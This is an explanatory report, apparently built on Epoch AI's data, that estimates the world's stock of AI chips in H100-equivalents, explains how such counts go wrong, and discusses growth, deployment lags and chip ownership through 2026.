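# The installed stock of AI chips and the largest training run it could support

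## Chips, operations and the H100-equivalent

AI accelerators (AI chips) are processors specialized for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them in data centers, sometimes hundreds of thousands to a site, and use them to train new models and run finished ones. The installed stock is all the accelerators in working order in data centers at a given date. Its size limits how much computation anyone can put into a single model, though no developer could gather all of it for one purpose. Most public figures are estimates because chip makers seldom publish how many units they sell and AI companies seldom disclose how they use them. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that reconstructs chip sales from financial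 reports, company statements and market analysts' work.

The stock matters to any plan for pausing AI development. If governments or companies stopped training new frontier models (the most capable of their day) for a year while factories kept shipping chips, the chips would accumulate in data centers, serving existing models or standing idle. When the restriction ended, their owners could use them for training at once. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the last quarter of a one-year pause would add about 2.5 times as much new computing power as the last quarter before the pause. Whether the first training run afterwards would grow as much depends on how many of those chips could work together and for how long.

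### What an accelerator does

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. The chip multiplies a weight by an input value, adds the product to a running total, and repeats this billions of times for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. An ordinary processor can run almost any program but does only a few of these steps at once. An accelerator uses much of its area for units that do many thousands at once, and has fast memory beside them to supply the weights.

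A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A total in FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The two are easy to confuse, especially because many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of the count. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, or nearly two thousand trillion operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running constantly at its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to do that much work, and a hundred thousand of them would take 29 days.

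A chip's peak speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip process more of them per second. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed. The H100's peak is therefore twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit arithmetic, and a FLOP/s figure given without its number format can be off by a factor of two.

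Developers train a large model in phases that load the chip differently. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Because all the text already exists, the chip can process thousands of positions in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. A checking program or another model grades each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Most of the text in this phase does not exist until the model generates it, one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

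Inference is running a model with its weights fixed, as when it answers a user. The model produces its output token by token, so the first half of every reinforcement learning step, in which it makes its attempts, is effectively inference. Developers also spend computing power on experiments that never lead directly to a product. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides the leading developers' use of chips into research, training and inference, and separates this from who owns the hardware.

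### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the peak that the chips achieve over the run. It is always below one because chips wait for data from memory and for results from one another, and in a large cluster some are out of order at any given moment. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults FLOP/s as a measure partly because the speed on a data sheet is a peak that the hardware reaches only under ideal conditions.

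With illustrative values of 100,000 H100s, 30 percent utilization and 90 days, a training run would use about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The chips have a combined peak of 1.979 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization, they perform 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 7.8 million seconds. The total is proportional to each of the three values, so a developer with twice the chips can do the same run in half the time or a run twice as large in the same time, as long as utilization holds up at the larger scale.

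A utilization figure depends on the number format of the peak speed it is measured against. A developer who reports a utilization of 40 percent may mean 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, which on an H100 is 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 40 percent by the 8-bit speed would then overstate the size of the training run by a factor of two.

### The H100-equivalent

The formula is simple for a cluster of identical chips, but the world's stock mixes several designers' products from several generations, so a count of chips is a poor measure of its computing power. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled over the same period because the newer chips were faster.

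Epoch AI gets around this by expressing every chip as a number of H100s. The documentation of its data-center database defines the H100-equivalent, or H100e, as follows:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit speed per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s)

The constant is the H100's peak speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity. Epoch AI halves this figure to get the "dense" speed, at which the chip performs every multiplication in full.

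Google's TPUv7 has a peak dense 8-bit speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 2.3, so a million TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak speed about 66 percent of an H100's, so it takes roughly one and a half of them to make one H100e.

The conversion uses 8-bit speeds because, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers, without sparsity. Outsiders cannot check this for the leading laboratories' latest models. For comparing chips, the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds usually matters little, since a chip with twice the H100's 8-bit speed will usually have about twice its 16-bit speed as well. The conversion also adds little uncertainty compared with the chip counts. Peak speeds are listed in public data sheets, whereas Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals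 for the numbers of chips sold mostly span a factor of about two from bottom to top.

### How a count goes wrong

Sparsity is the most common source of error. Nvidia's recent chips can skip part of the work when two of every four neighboring weights are zero, which doubles the nominal speed for models pruned to that pattern. As far as outsiders can tell, frontier developers do not train this way, but Nvidia normally advertises the doubled figure. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip pages from a semiconductor research firm, lists a dense 4-bit speed of 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Its dense 8-bit speed is half that, 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which makes the chip worth 2.3 H100e. But 9 × 10¹⁵ is also its 8-bit speed with sparsity. Anyone who takes either 9 × 10¹⁵ figure from a data sheet and divides it by the H100's dense 8-bit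 speed will count each B200 as 4.5 H100e and double their estimate of the fleet's total H100e.

The H100-equivalent is harder to apply to older chips, which may lack fast 8-bit arithmetic. The definition accepts 8-bit operations on either floating-point numbers (FP8) or whole numbers (INT8). Nvidia's A100, the flagship before the H100, has INT8 units with a dense peak of 624 × 10¹² operations per second, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. But it has no FP8 units, and developers train on it in 16-bit arithmetic at no more than 312 × 10¹² operations per second. Compared with an H100 training in FP8, an A100 therefore contributes about 0.16 H100e, half its nominal value. For a chip with no fast 8-bit arithmetic of either kind, it makes sense to use the 16-bit speed, which is the most the chip could contribute to the run. These adjustments don't change the world total much, because Nvidia was already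 winding down A100 sales in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out.

Misreading the word "chip" can cause much larger errors. Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs in combination with its Grace processor, an ordinary CPU. One GB200 "superchip" holds one Grace and two B200 GPUs, and one GB200 NVL72 server rack holds 36 superchips, hence 72 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 individual GPUs. Each GPU in a GB200 system is rated at about 2.5 H100e, 10 percent faster than a standalone B200, so 50,000 of them equal about 125,000 H100e. If "chips" meant superchips, the total would be 250,000 H100e, and if it meant racks, 9 million. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, which estimates how many users the world's chips could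 serve, avoids the ambiguity by counting individual GPUs. It counts 1.9 million in GB200 systems and 1.5 million in GB300 systems at the end of 2025.

A Blackwell GPU can be counted as one chip or two, because each package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI explains that he was counting dies, so the number of GPUs in the usual sense was 3 million. Epoch AI's own model, which starts from Nvidia's revenue and divides by estimated prices, gave 2.54 million for the same date. That is about 15 percent lower, which is good agreement for such different methods. Reading Huang's figure as 6 million packages would have suggested that the model undercounted Blackwell GPUs by more than half.

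### Arithmetic and memory

Careful reading prevents all these errors, but it can't fix another weakness of the unit, which is that it reflects only peak speed. A chip's usefulness also depends on things like how much data its memory holds, how fast that memory can deliver it (the bandwidth), and how quickly chips pass results to one another. Engineers often estimate a chip's real speed on a task by calculating how long the arithmetic and the memory traffic would each take, then using the longer time.

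An H100 can fetch 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, it can perform 591 operations at peak. When it generates text for one user with a model whose weights take up one byte each, it has to fetch every weight for each token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is only two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Serving many users together lets the chip use each fetched weight for all of them, and at about 300 simultaneous requests, computing takes as long as fetching the weights. But each request also has its own stored record of the conversation so far (the cache), which the chip has to fetch separately. When conversations are long, fetching the caches can keep memory the bottleneck regardless of the number of simultaneous requests.

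Memory bandwidth hardly limits pretraining, because thousands of tokens share each fetch of the model's weights. That is why Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate in general and most accurate for model training, which is typically limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. This description fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate its attempts before learning from them.

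The H20 is the clearest example of a chip whose H100-equivalent rating reflects its arithmetic speed but not its memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as a downgraded chip from the H100's generation that Nvidia designed to comply with American export thresholds for China. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to 15 percent of the H100's but kept a strong memory system. In the table, the memory figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis, and those for the H20 come from Nvidia's published specifications. The last column is peak speed divided by bandwidth.

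| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) | H100e | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.30 × 10¹⁵ | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 74 |
| H100 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 591 |
| H200 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 412 |
| B200 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.27 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 563 |

Analysts cited by Reuters in February 2025 estimated that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips are equivalent to about 150,000 H100s for pretraining, but could match nearly 1.2 million for generating text when memory bandwidth is the limit. The difference is smaller for the H200, which counts as exactly one H100e but has 43 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100 it replaced.

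Epoch AI has since built a separate measure for this kind of work, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Jason Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once in agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task over many steps. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the model processes about a thousand new ones. One GB300, the successor to the GB200, is equivalent to eight H200s by this index and about two and a half by peak 8-bit speed.

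Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they supplied half of the stock's peak speed and about 73 percent of its agentic inference capacity, so one H100e of Blackwell provided about 2.7 times as much of this capacity as an average H100e of other chips.

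These figures are modelled estimates of what the hardware could do, and they don't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the comparisons between chips still hold. If older chips with more mature software come closer to their predicted speed, the GB300's real advantage over the H200 is closer to four times than eight, which would still exceed the ratio between the two chips in H100e.

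A reinforcement learning run falls between the two measures because it alternates between generating attempts, which is usually limited by memory, and updating the weights, which is usually limited by arithmetic. This suggests that in the year to mid-2026 the stock's capacity for such runs grew by a factor of between 2.6, the growth measured in H100e, and 4.6. The more of its training a developer does by reinforcement learning, the more a count in H100e understates what the newest chips would add.

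Some new chips fit the H100-equivalent poorly because they are built only for inference. In August 2026 OpenAI presented one such chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom. It has 216 GiB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s, nearly twice the B200's. OpenAI measured its throughput per kilowatt at 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, it does not train models. Counting such chips at their peak speed therefore overstates the compute available for pretraining, but excluding them leaves out machines that could generate the attempts for a reinforcement learning run while other chips update the weights.

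## How many accelerators exist and how many are running

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold accelerators with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This total is the sum of estimated sales since 2022. Between 12 and 16 million H100e of it was running in data centers at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's growth figures for 2026 gives about 42 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026, with 26 to 33 million running.

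### From revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the accuracy of any estimate of the total depends mainly on how well outsiders can count its chips. The company reports quarterly revenue but not unit sales. It divides data-center revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which covers GPUs, the processors and boards that go with them, and a little software and cloud rental. Compute brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, about 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue comes from hardware.

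To estimate chip counts from revenue, Epoch AI needs to know how the revenue splits among products and each product's price. Nvidia's executives disclose much of this split when they discuss results with investors. For instance, they said that Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Two quarters later, the B300, the upgraded GPU in GB300 systems, accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

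Prices are harder to establish, since Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020. In March 2024, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for the H100. Six months later, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as putting it at $20,000 to $23,000. The best evidence comes from Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that Nvidia had taken in $100 billion for 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200), excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI uses an average price that falls from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025.

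Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, and the extra parts inflate its compute revenue. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38 percent more than its GPUs alone. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, so Nvidia collects only a small part of that premium. Epoch AI estimates that the extra parts made up less than 10 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2023, and it widens its price ranges to allow for them. If Epoch's average price were 10 percent too high, its GPU count would be 9 percent too low.

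### July to September 2025, step by step

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter and reassigns the chips to calendar quarters. In the January 2026 edition of its sales table, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $39.5 billion of accelerators between July and September 2025, including $23.3 billion of B300s. Dividing the B300 revenue by an average price of $43,000 gives 541,000 chips, or 1.37 million H100e at 2.53 H100e each. Epoch AI uses the same method for the other products.

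| Nvidia product | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

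The table is consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Multiplying the number of chips by their prices for February to October 2025 gives roughly $107 billion, and hardware would account for $105 to $110 billion of the $111.0 billion that Nvidia reported. The prices and the split between products remain uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the B300 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, or about 17 percent either way.

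In the same quarter, Google's TPUs added 0.80 million H100e, AMD's GPUs 0.20 million and Huawei's Ascend chips 0.13 million. The January table also lists 0.39 million for Amazon, which Epoch AI later revised to about 0.22 million. With the revised figure, the world total for the quarter is 3.7 million H100e, of which Nvidia supplied 64 percent.

### Nvidia's own totals

Huang's statement is the most direct test of the revenue method. Epoch AI's model estimated that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, close to his figure of 4 million. But Epoch AI adjusted its prices with his figure in view, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the researchers found a bug that had made the code use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count further above Huang's number, so they raised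 their price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had started.

The revenue figures also differ. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's compute revenue to the H100 and H200, while Huang cited $100 billion. Rounding, server parts, or sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU that Epoch AI does not count separately, could explain part of the gap. None of these obviously explains all of it.

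The Blackwell count, which came out 15 percent below Huang's 3 million, is a cleaner test. For both generations together, Epoch AI estimates 6.8 million GPUs to Huang's 7 million, a difference of 2 percent. But his total includes more Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each, so it represents about 8 percent more computing power. Another Nvidia statement suggests that the model's Blackwell estimate is too low. The company said that by April 2025 hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At 72 GPUs per rack, that pace would use about 940,000 GPUs in a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only 650,000 Blackwells to all customers from April to June. The weekly figure may describe a short peak, but if the model's estimate for Nvidia is wrong, it is probably too low.

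### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs the TPU and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which completes the physical design and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65 percent of that, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google. To convert that revenue into a number of chips, it estimates the price of a TPU by dividing the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60 percent margin Google would pay $5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500. At a 50 percent margin it would pay $10,000, and the same revenue would buy 25 percent more chips. Other analysts' prices for the TPUv7 range from $8,000 to $13,000.

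The mix of TPU generations is less certain than the revenue. Google does not publish the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate it. The TPUv6e costs about 50 percent more than the v5e it replaced but is 4.7 times as fast, so how much computing power Google got for its money depends on when the factories switched. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that they had switched faster than it had assumed. It raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5 percent and its estimate of their combined computing power by 36 percent, or about 0.8 million H100e.

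Epoch AI at first had no unit or revenue figure for Amazon, so it estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the two sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that this was 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all those in existence. A model with these assumptions gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published version gave 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" over 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted that number in March, which removed about 0.7 million H100e from the world total and nearly cancelled the TPU revision. The site counts may have been right, but most of the uncertainty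 came from guessing what share of the chips was elsewhere.

AMD reports its AI GPUs and server processors as a single business. The firmest public number for the GPUs alone is their 2024 revenue, which was more than $5 billion. For the first three quarters of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that GPUs brought in 25 to 53 percent of AMD's data-center revenue, depending on the quarter. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing GPU revenue by prices that are also uncertain, in one case by a factor of two.

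Huawei publishes nothing comparable, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The U.S. Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs, or about 530,000 H100e. If the Commerce Department's figure covered all Ascends and every one were a 910C, the total would be about 150,000 H100e. Using that total instead of Epoch AI's would lower the world total at the end of 2025 by only 2 percent.

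The sizes of the five designers' shipments make the total steadier than its parts. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* has Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. If the counts for AMD, Amazon and Huawei were all wrong by half in the same direction, the quarter's total would move by about 6 percent. A 15 percent error on Nvidia alone would move it by 10 percent. (The chart is probably not a second, independent count. It uses Epoch AI's unit, and its Huawei figure matches Epoch AI's quarterly estimate to the thousand.)

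Epoch AI leaves out several other kinds of chip, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and those of startups such as Cerebras and Groq. It believes together they make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

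### Estimates that start elsewhere

Most analysts' figures are of limited use for checking Epoch AI's total, because Epoch AI already uses them for its prices and volumes. Counts of what customers bought are more independent. In late 2024 the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia GPUs Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle bought that year. The estimates, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, add up to 1.2 million. Nvidia's statements to investors suggest that these five companies accounted for 50 to 60 percent of its data-center revenue. If they bought about the same share of its chips, Nvidia sold 2.0 to 2.4 million in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 2.7 million H100s and H200s for that year, so Omdia's figures imply a total 10 to 25 percent lower. Omdia may have counted too few. It credited Meta with 224,000 GPUs, but Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned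 to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed that it did.

Analysts can also estimate the number of accelerators from factory output. TSMC mounts an accelerator's processor dies and memory side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, rather than the processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. An analyst who knows how TSMC divided its packaging capacity among customers can therefore estimate output without using revenue or prices. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used this method to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. If 2025 output was about four times that of 2024, as SemiAnalysis estimates, the total for the two years would be 1.4 million. Amazon disclosed almost exactly that number a year later, although chips are packaged some time before delivery, so the two figures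 cover slightly different sets of chips.

OpenAI's power capacity provides a check on the assumed mix of chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to about 400,000 H100e for 2024 and 1.7 million for 2025 by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for a deployment lag. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady rate through the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, and OpenAI paid about $2 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI found that plausible rental prices lead to a broadly similar estimate of OpenAI's capacity. This supports the assumed chip mix and power draw, but it provides little information about how many chips Nvidia sold to everyone else.

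### Sold, delivered and running

A chip can appear in a designer's revenue months before it is used. Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chip. The manufacturer then has to build and ship the server, and the buyer has to install, connect and test it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts, as far as possible, chips that buyers have received and can install, but the evidence does not always match this definition. The TPU figures reflect chips that Broadcom has produced, and Amazon's word "landed" could mean either delivered or operating.

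In a rare disclosure about installation time, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money. By late 2025, it said this had fallen to "within weeks". A fast installer could therefore have chips running less than one quarter after delivery, but the total lag also includes the time between the recorded sale and delivery.

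Epoch AI estimates how many chips are running by assuming a lag between sale and operation. With a lag of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those that designers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, the count includes only chips sold by the end of June, about 12 million. The choice of lag matters more than most of the uncertainties in the sales figures because so much of the stock is new. When sales grow 2.5 times a year, 20 percent of all chips ever sold were sold in the latest quarter, and 37 percent in the latest two.

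A shortage of electricity could lengthen the lag, since chips can't run at a site without enough power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when the estimated total was just over 15 million H100e, puts the chips' own power demand at more than 10 gigawatts. Data centers typically draw about twice as much power as their chips, so running the whole stock would have taken more than 20 gigawatts.

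This backlog stood at 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a pause in training would give owners time to clear it.

### Retired and failed chips

Epoch AI does not subtract retired or broken chips, so its cumulative total counts everything sold since 2022. It assumes chips typically last three to six years. The omission makes little difference for now. According to its table, designers sold about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023 combined, so even if all of those chips were out of service by the end of 2025, the total would fall by only 8 percent. By September 2026 the same chips made up about 4 percent of the extrapolated total.

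Newer chips also fail. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the average H100e in the stock is about 13 months old. To illustrate, if 5 percent of the chips broke down beyond repair each year, about 5 percent of the cumulative total would have been lost. Retirements and failures would remove a larger share if sales stopped growing, because the average chip would get older.

### How fast the stock is growing

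Epoch AI's best-known growth estimate is that quarterly sales, measured in H100e, have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which means they double every seven months. The 90 percent interval is 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI calculated the growth rate from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of quarterly sales. The interval reflects how widely the quarters scatter around that line. It does not account for possible errors in the underlying prices or a change in the growth rate.

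Comparing two quarters gives nearly the same answer. According to the January table, sales rose from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to about 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 3.4 times a year. Part of this rise is an artifact, because Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI says these companies supplied less than 10 percent of production at the start of that year, but in its own table they supply about a quarter of the H100e for the first three months, partly because it spread Amazon's and Huawei's annual totals evenly over the year. Leaving out all three companies lowers the growth rate only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 times a year.

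Epoch AI now estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The 3.3 figure averages over both periods, so it is too high to use for projections. An older Epoch AI series, for Nvidia alone, shows computing power growing 2.3 times a year since 2019, which suggests that 2023 was the exception. Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recognized no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July.

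The total stock of AI chips can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales. The stock tripled in 2025, when it was still catching up with the surge in sales. Li estimates that it grew by a factor of 2.6 over the year to mid-2026, close to the growth rate of sales.

### The total in September 2026

Extrapolating from these published rates gives a world total of 31 to 33 million H100e in June 2026, though this doesn't replace a count from 2026 sales data. The lower figure is the 12 million H100e sold by June 2025 multiplied by Li's annual growth factor of 2.6. The higher figure starts from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Designers sold about 4.5 million of those in the last quarter, and growth of 2.5 times a year means 26 percent more each quarter, which adds 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.1 million in the second. The two results differ by only 6 percent, but both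 rest on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error in its prices.

The same trend adds 9 million H100e from July to September, bringing the total sold to about 42 million. Of these, 33 million were running at the end of September if chips take one quarter to deploy, or 26 million if they take two.

Shipments of Google's chips grew at about the trend rate over three quarters, but almost all the growth came in the last one. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about double the figure for the last quarter of 2025. Growth at the trend rate would have brought shipments to 1.9 million. Second-quarter shipments were only about 1 million. Broadcom expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter to $21.7 billion in the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue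 to double in 2027*.

Nvidia's sales affect the total more, and a lull before Rubin could have kept them below the trend. If world sales had grown only twofold a year from the end of 2025, the total in September would be 39 million H100e, compared with 45 million at the older rate of 3.3 times a year. Both are within 8 percent of the central estimate. Changing the assumed deployment lag from one quarter to two makes a much larger difference.

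## Who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the American company Oracle rents a large cluster of chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts this cluster as part of China's computing power, while Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. At the end of 2025, China had about 5 percent of the world stock by Epoch AI's count of legal owners and about 14 percent by ChinaTalk's count, which adds smuggled and rented chips.

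### Owners

The latest full set of ownership estimates is for the end of 2025. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own TPUs made up three-quarters of that capacity and Nvidia chips the rest.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
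| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 million | |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | just over 1 million | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.81–0.87 million |
| Owners of chips smuggled into China | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million | |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 million | |
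| All others | about 2.6 million | |

The five hyperscalers together owned 71 percent of the stock, or about 14.2 million H100e. The figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is this total minus Google's and Meta's shares, and the last row is the rest of the world total. Microsoft was probably the second-largest owner. It accounts for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which corresponds to around 2.8 million H100e.

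Most of the unnamed owners are probably neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud. Its total includes about 70,000 H100e that it had bought but not yet switched on.

Epoch AI counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even if outside investors hold part of the site, as they do at Colossus 2, one of xAI's two campuses near Memphis. Epoch AI's ownership methodology puts xAI's holdings at a seventh to a quarter of the Nvidia capacity at each of the four largest hyperscalers. That conflicts with the table, because xAI's 0.55 million H100e is 45 percent of Google's 1.23 million. Epoch AI took the Google figure from the same ownership data, so the stated range is probably a mistake.

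### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Through 2025 Google owned all TPUs and Amazon all Trainiums, so the difficult part is working out who owns Nvidia's chips. Nvidia rarely says what a particular customer bought, so Epoch AI estimates each customer's purchases by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers as a group, analysts' estimates for individual customers, and the customers' capital spending.

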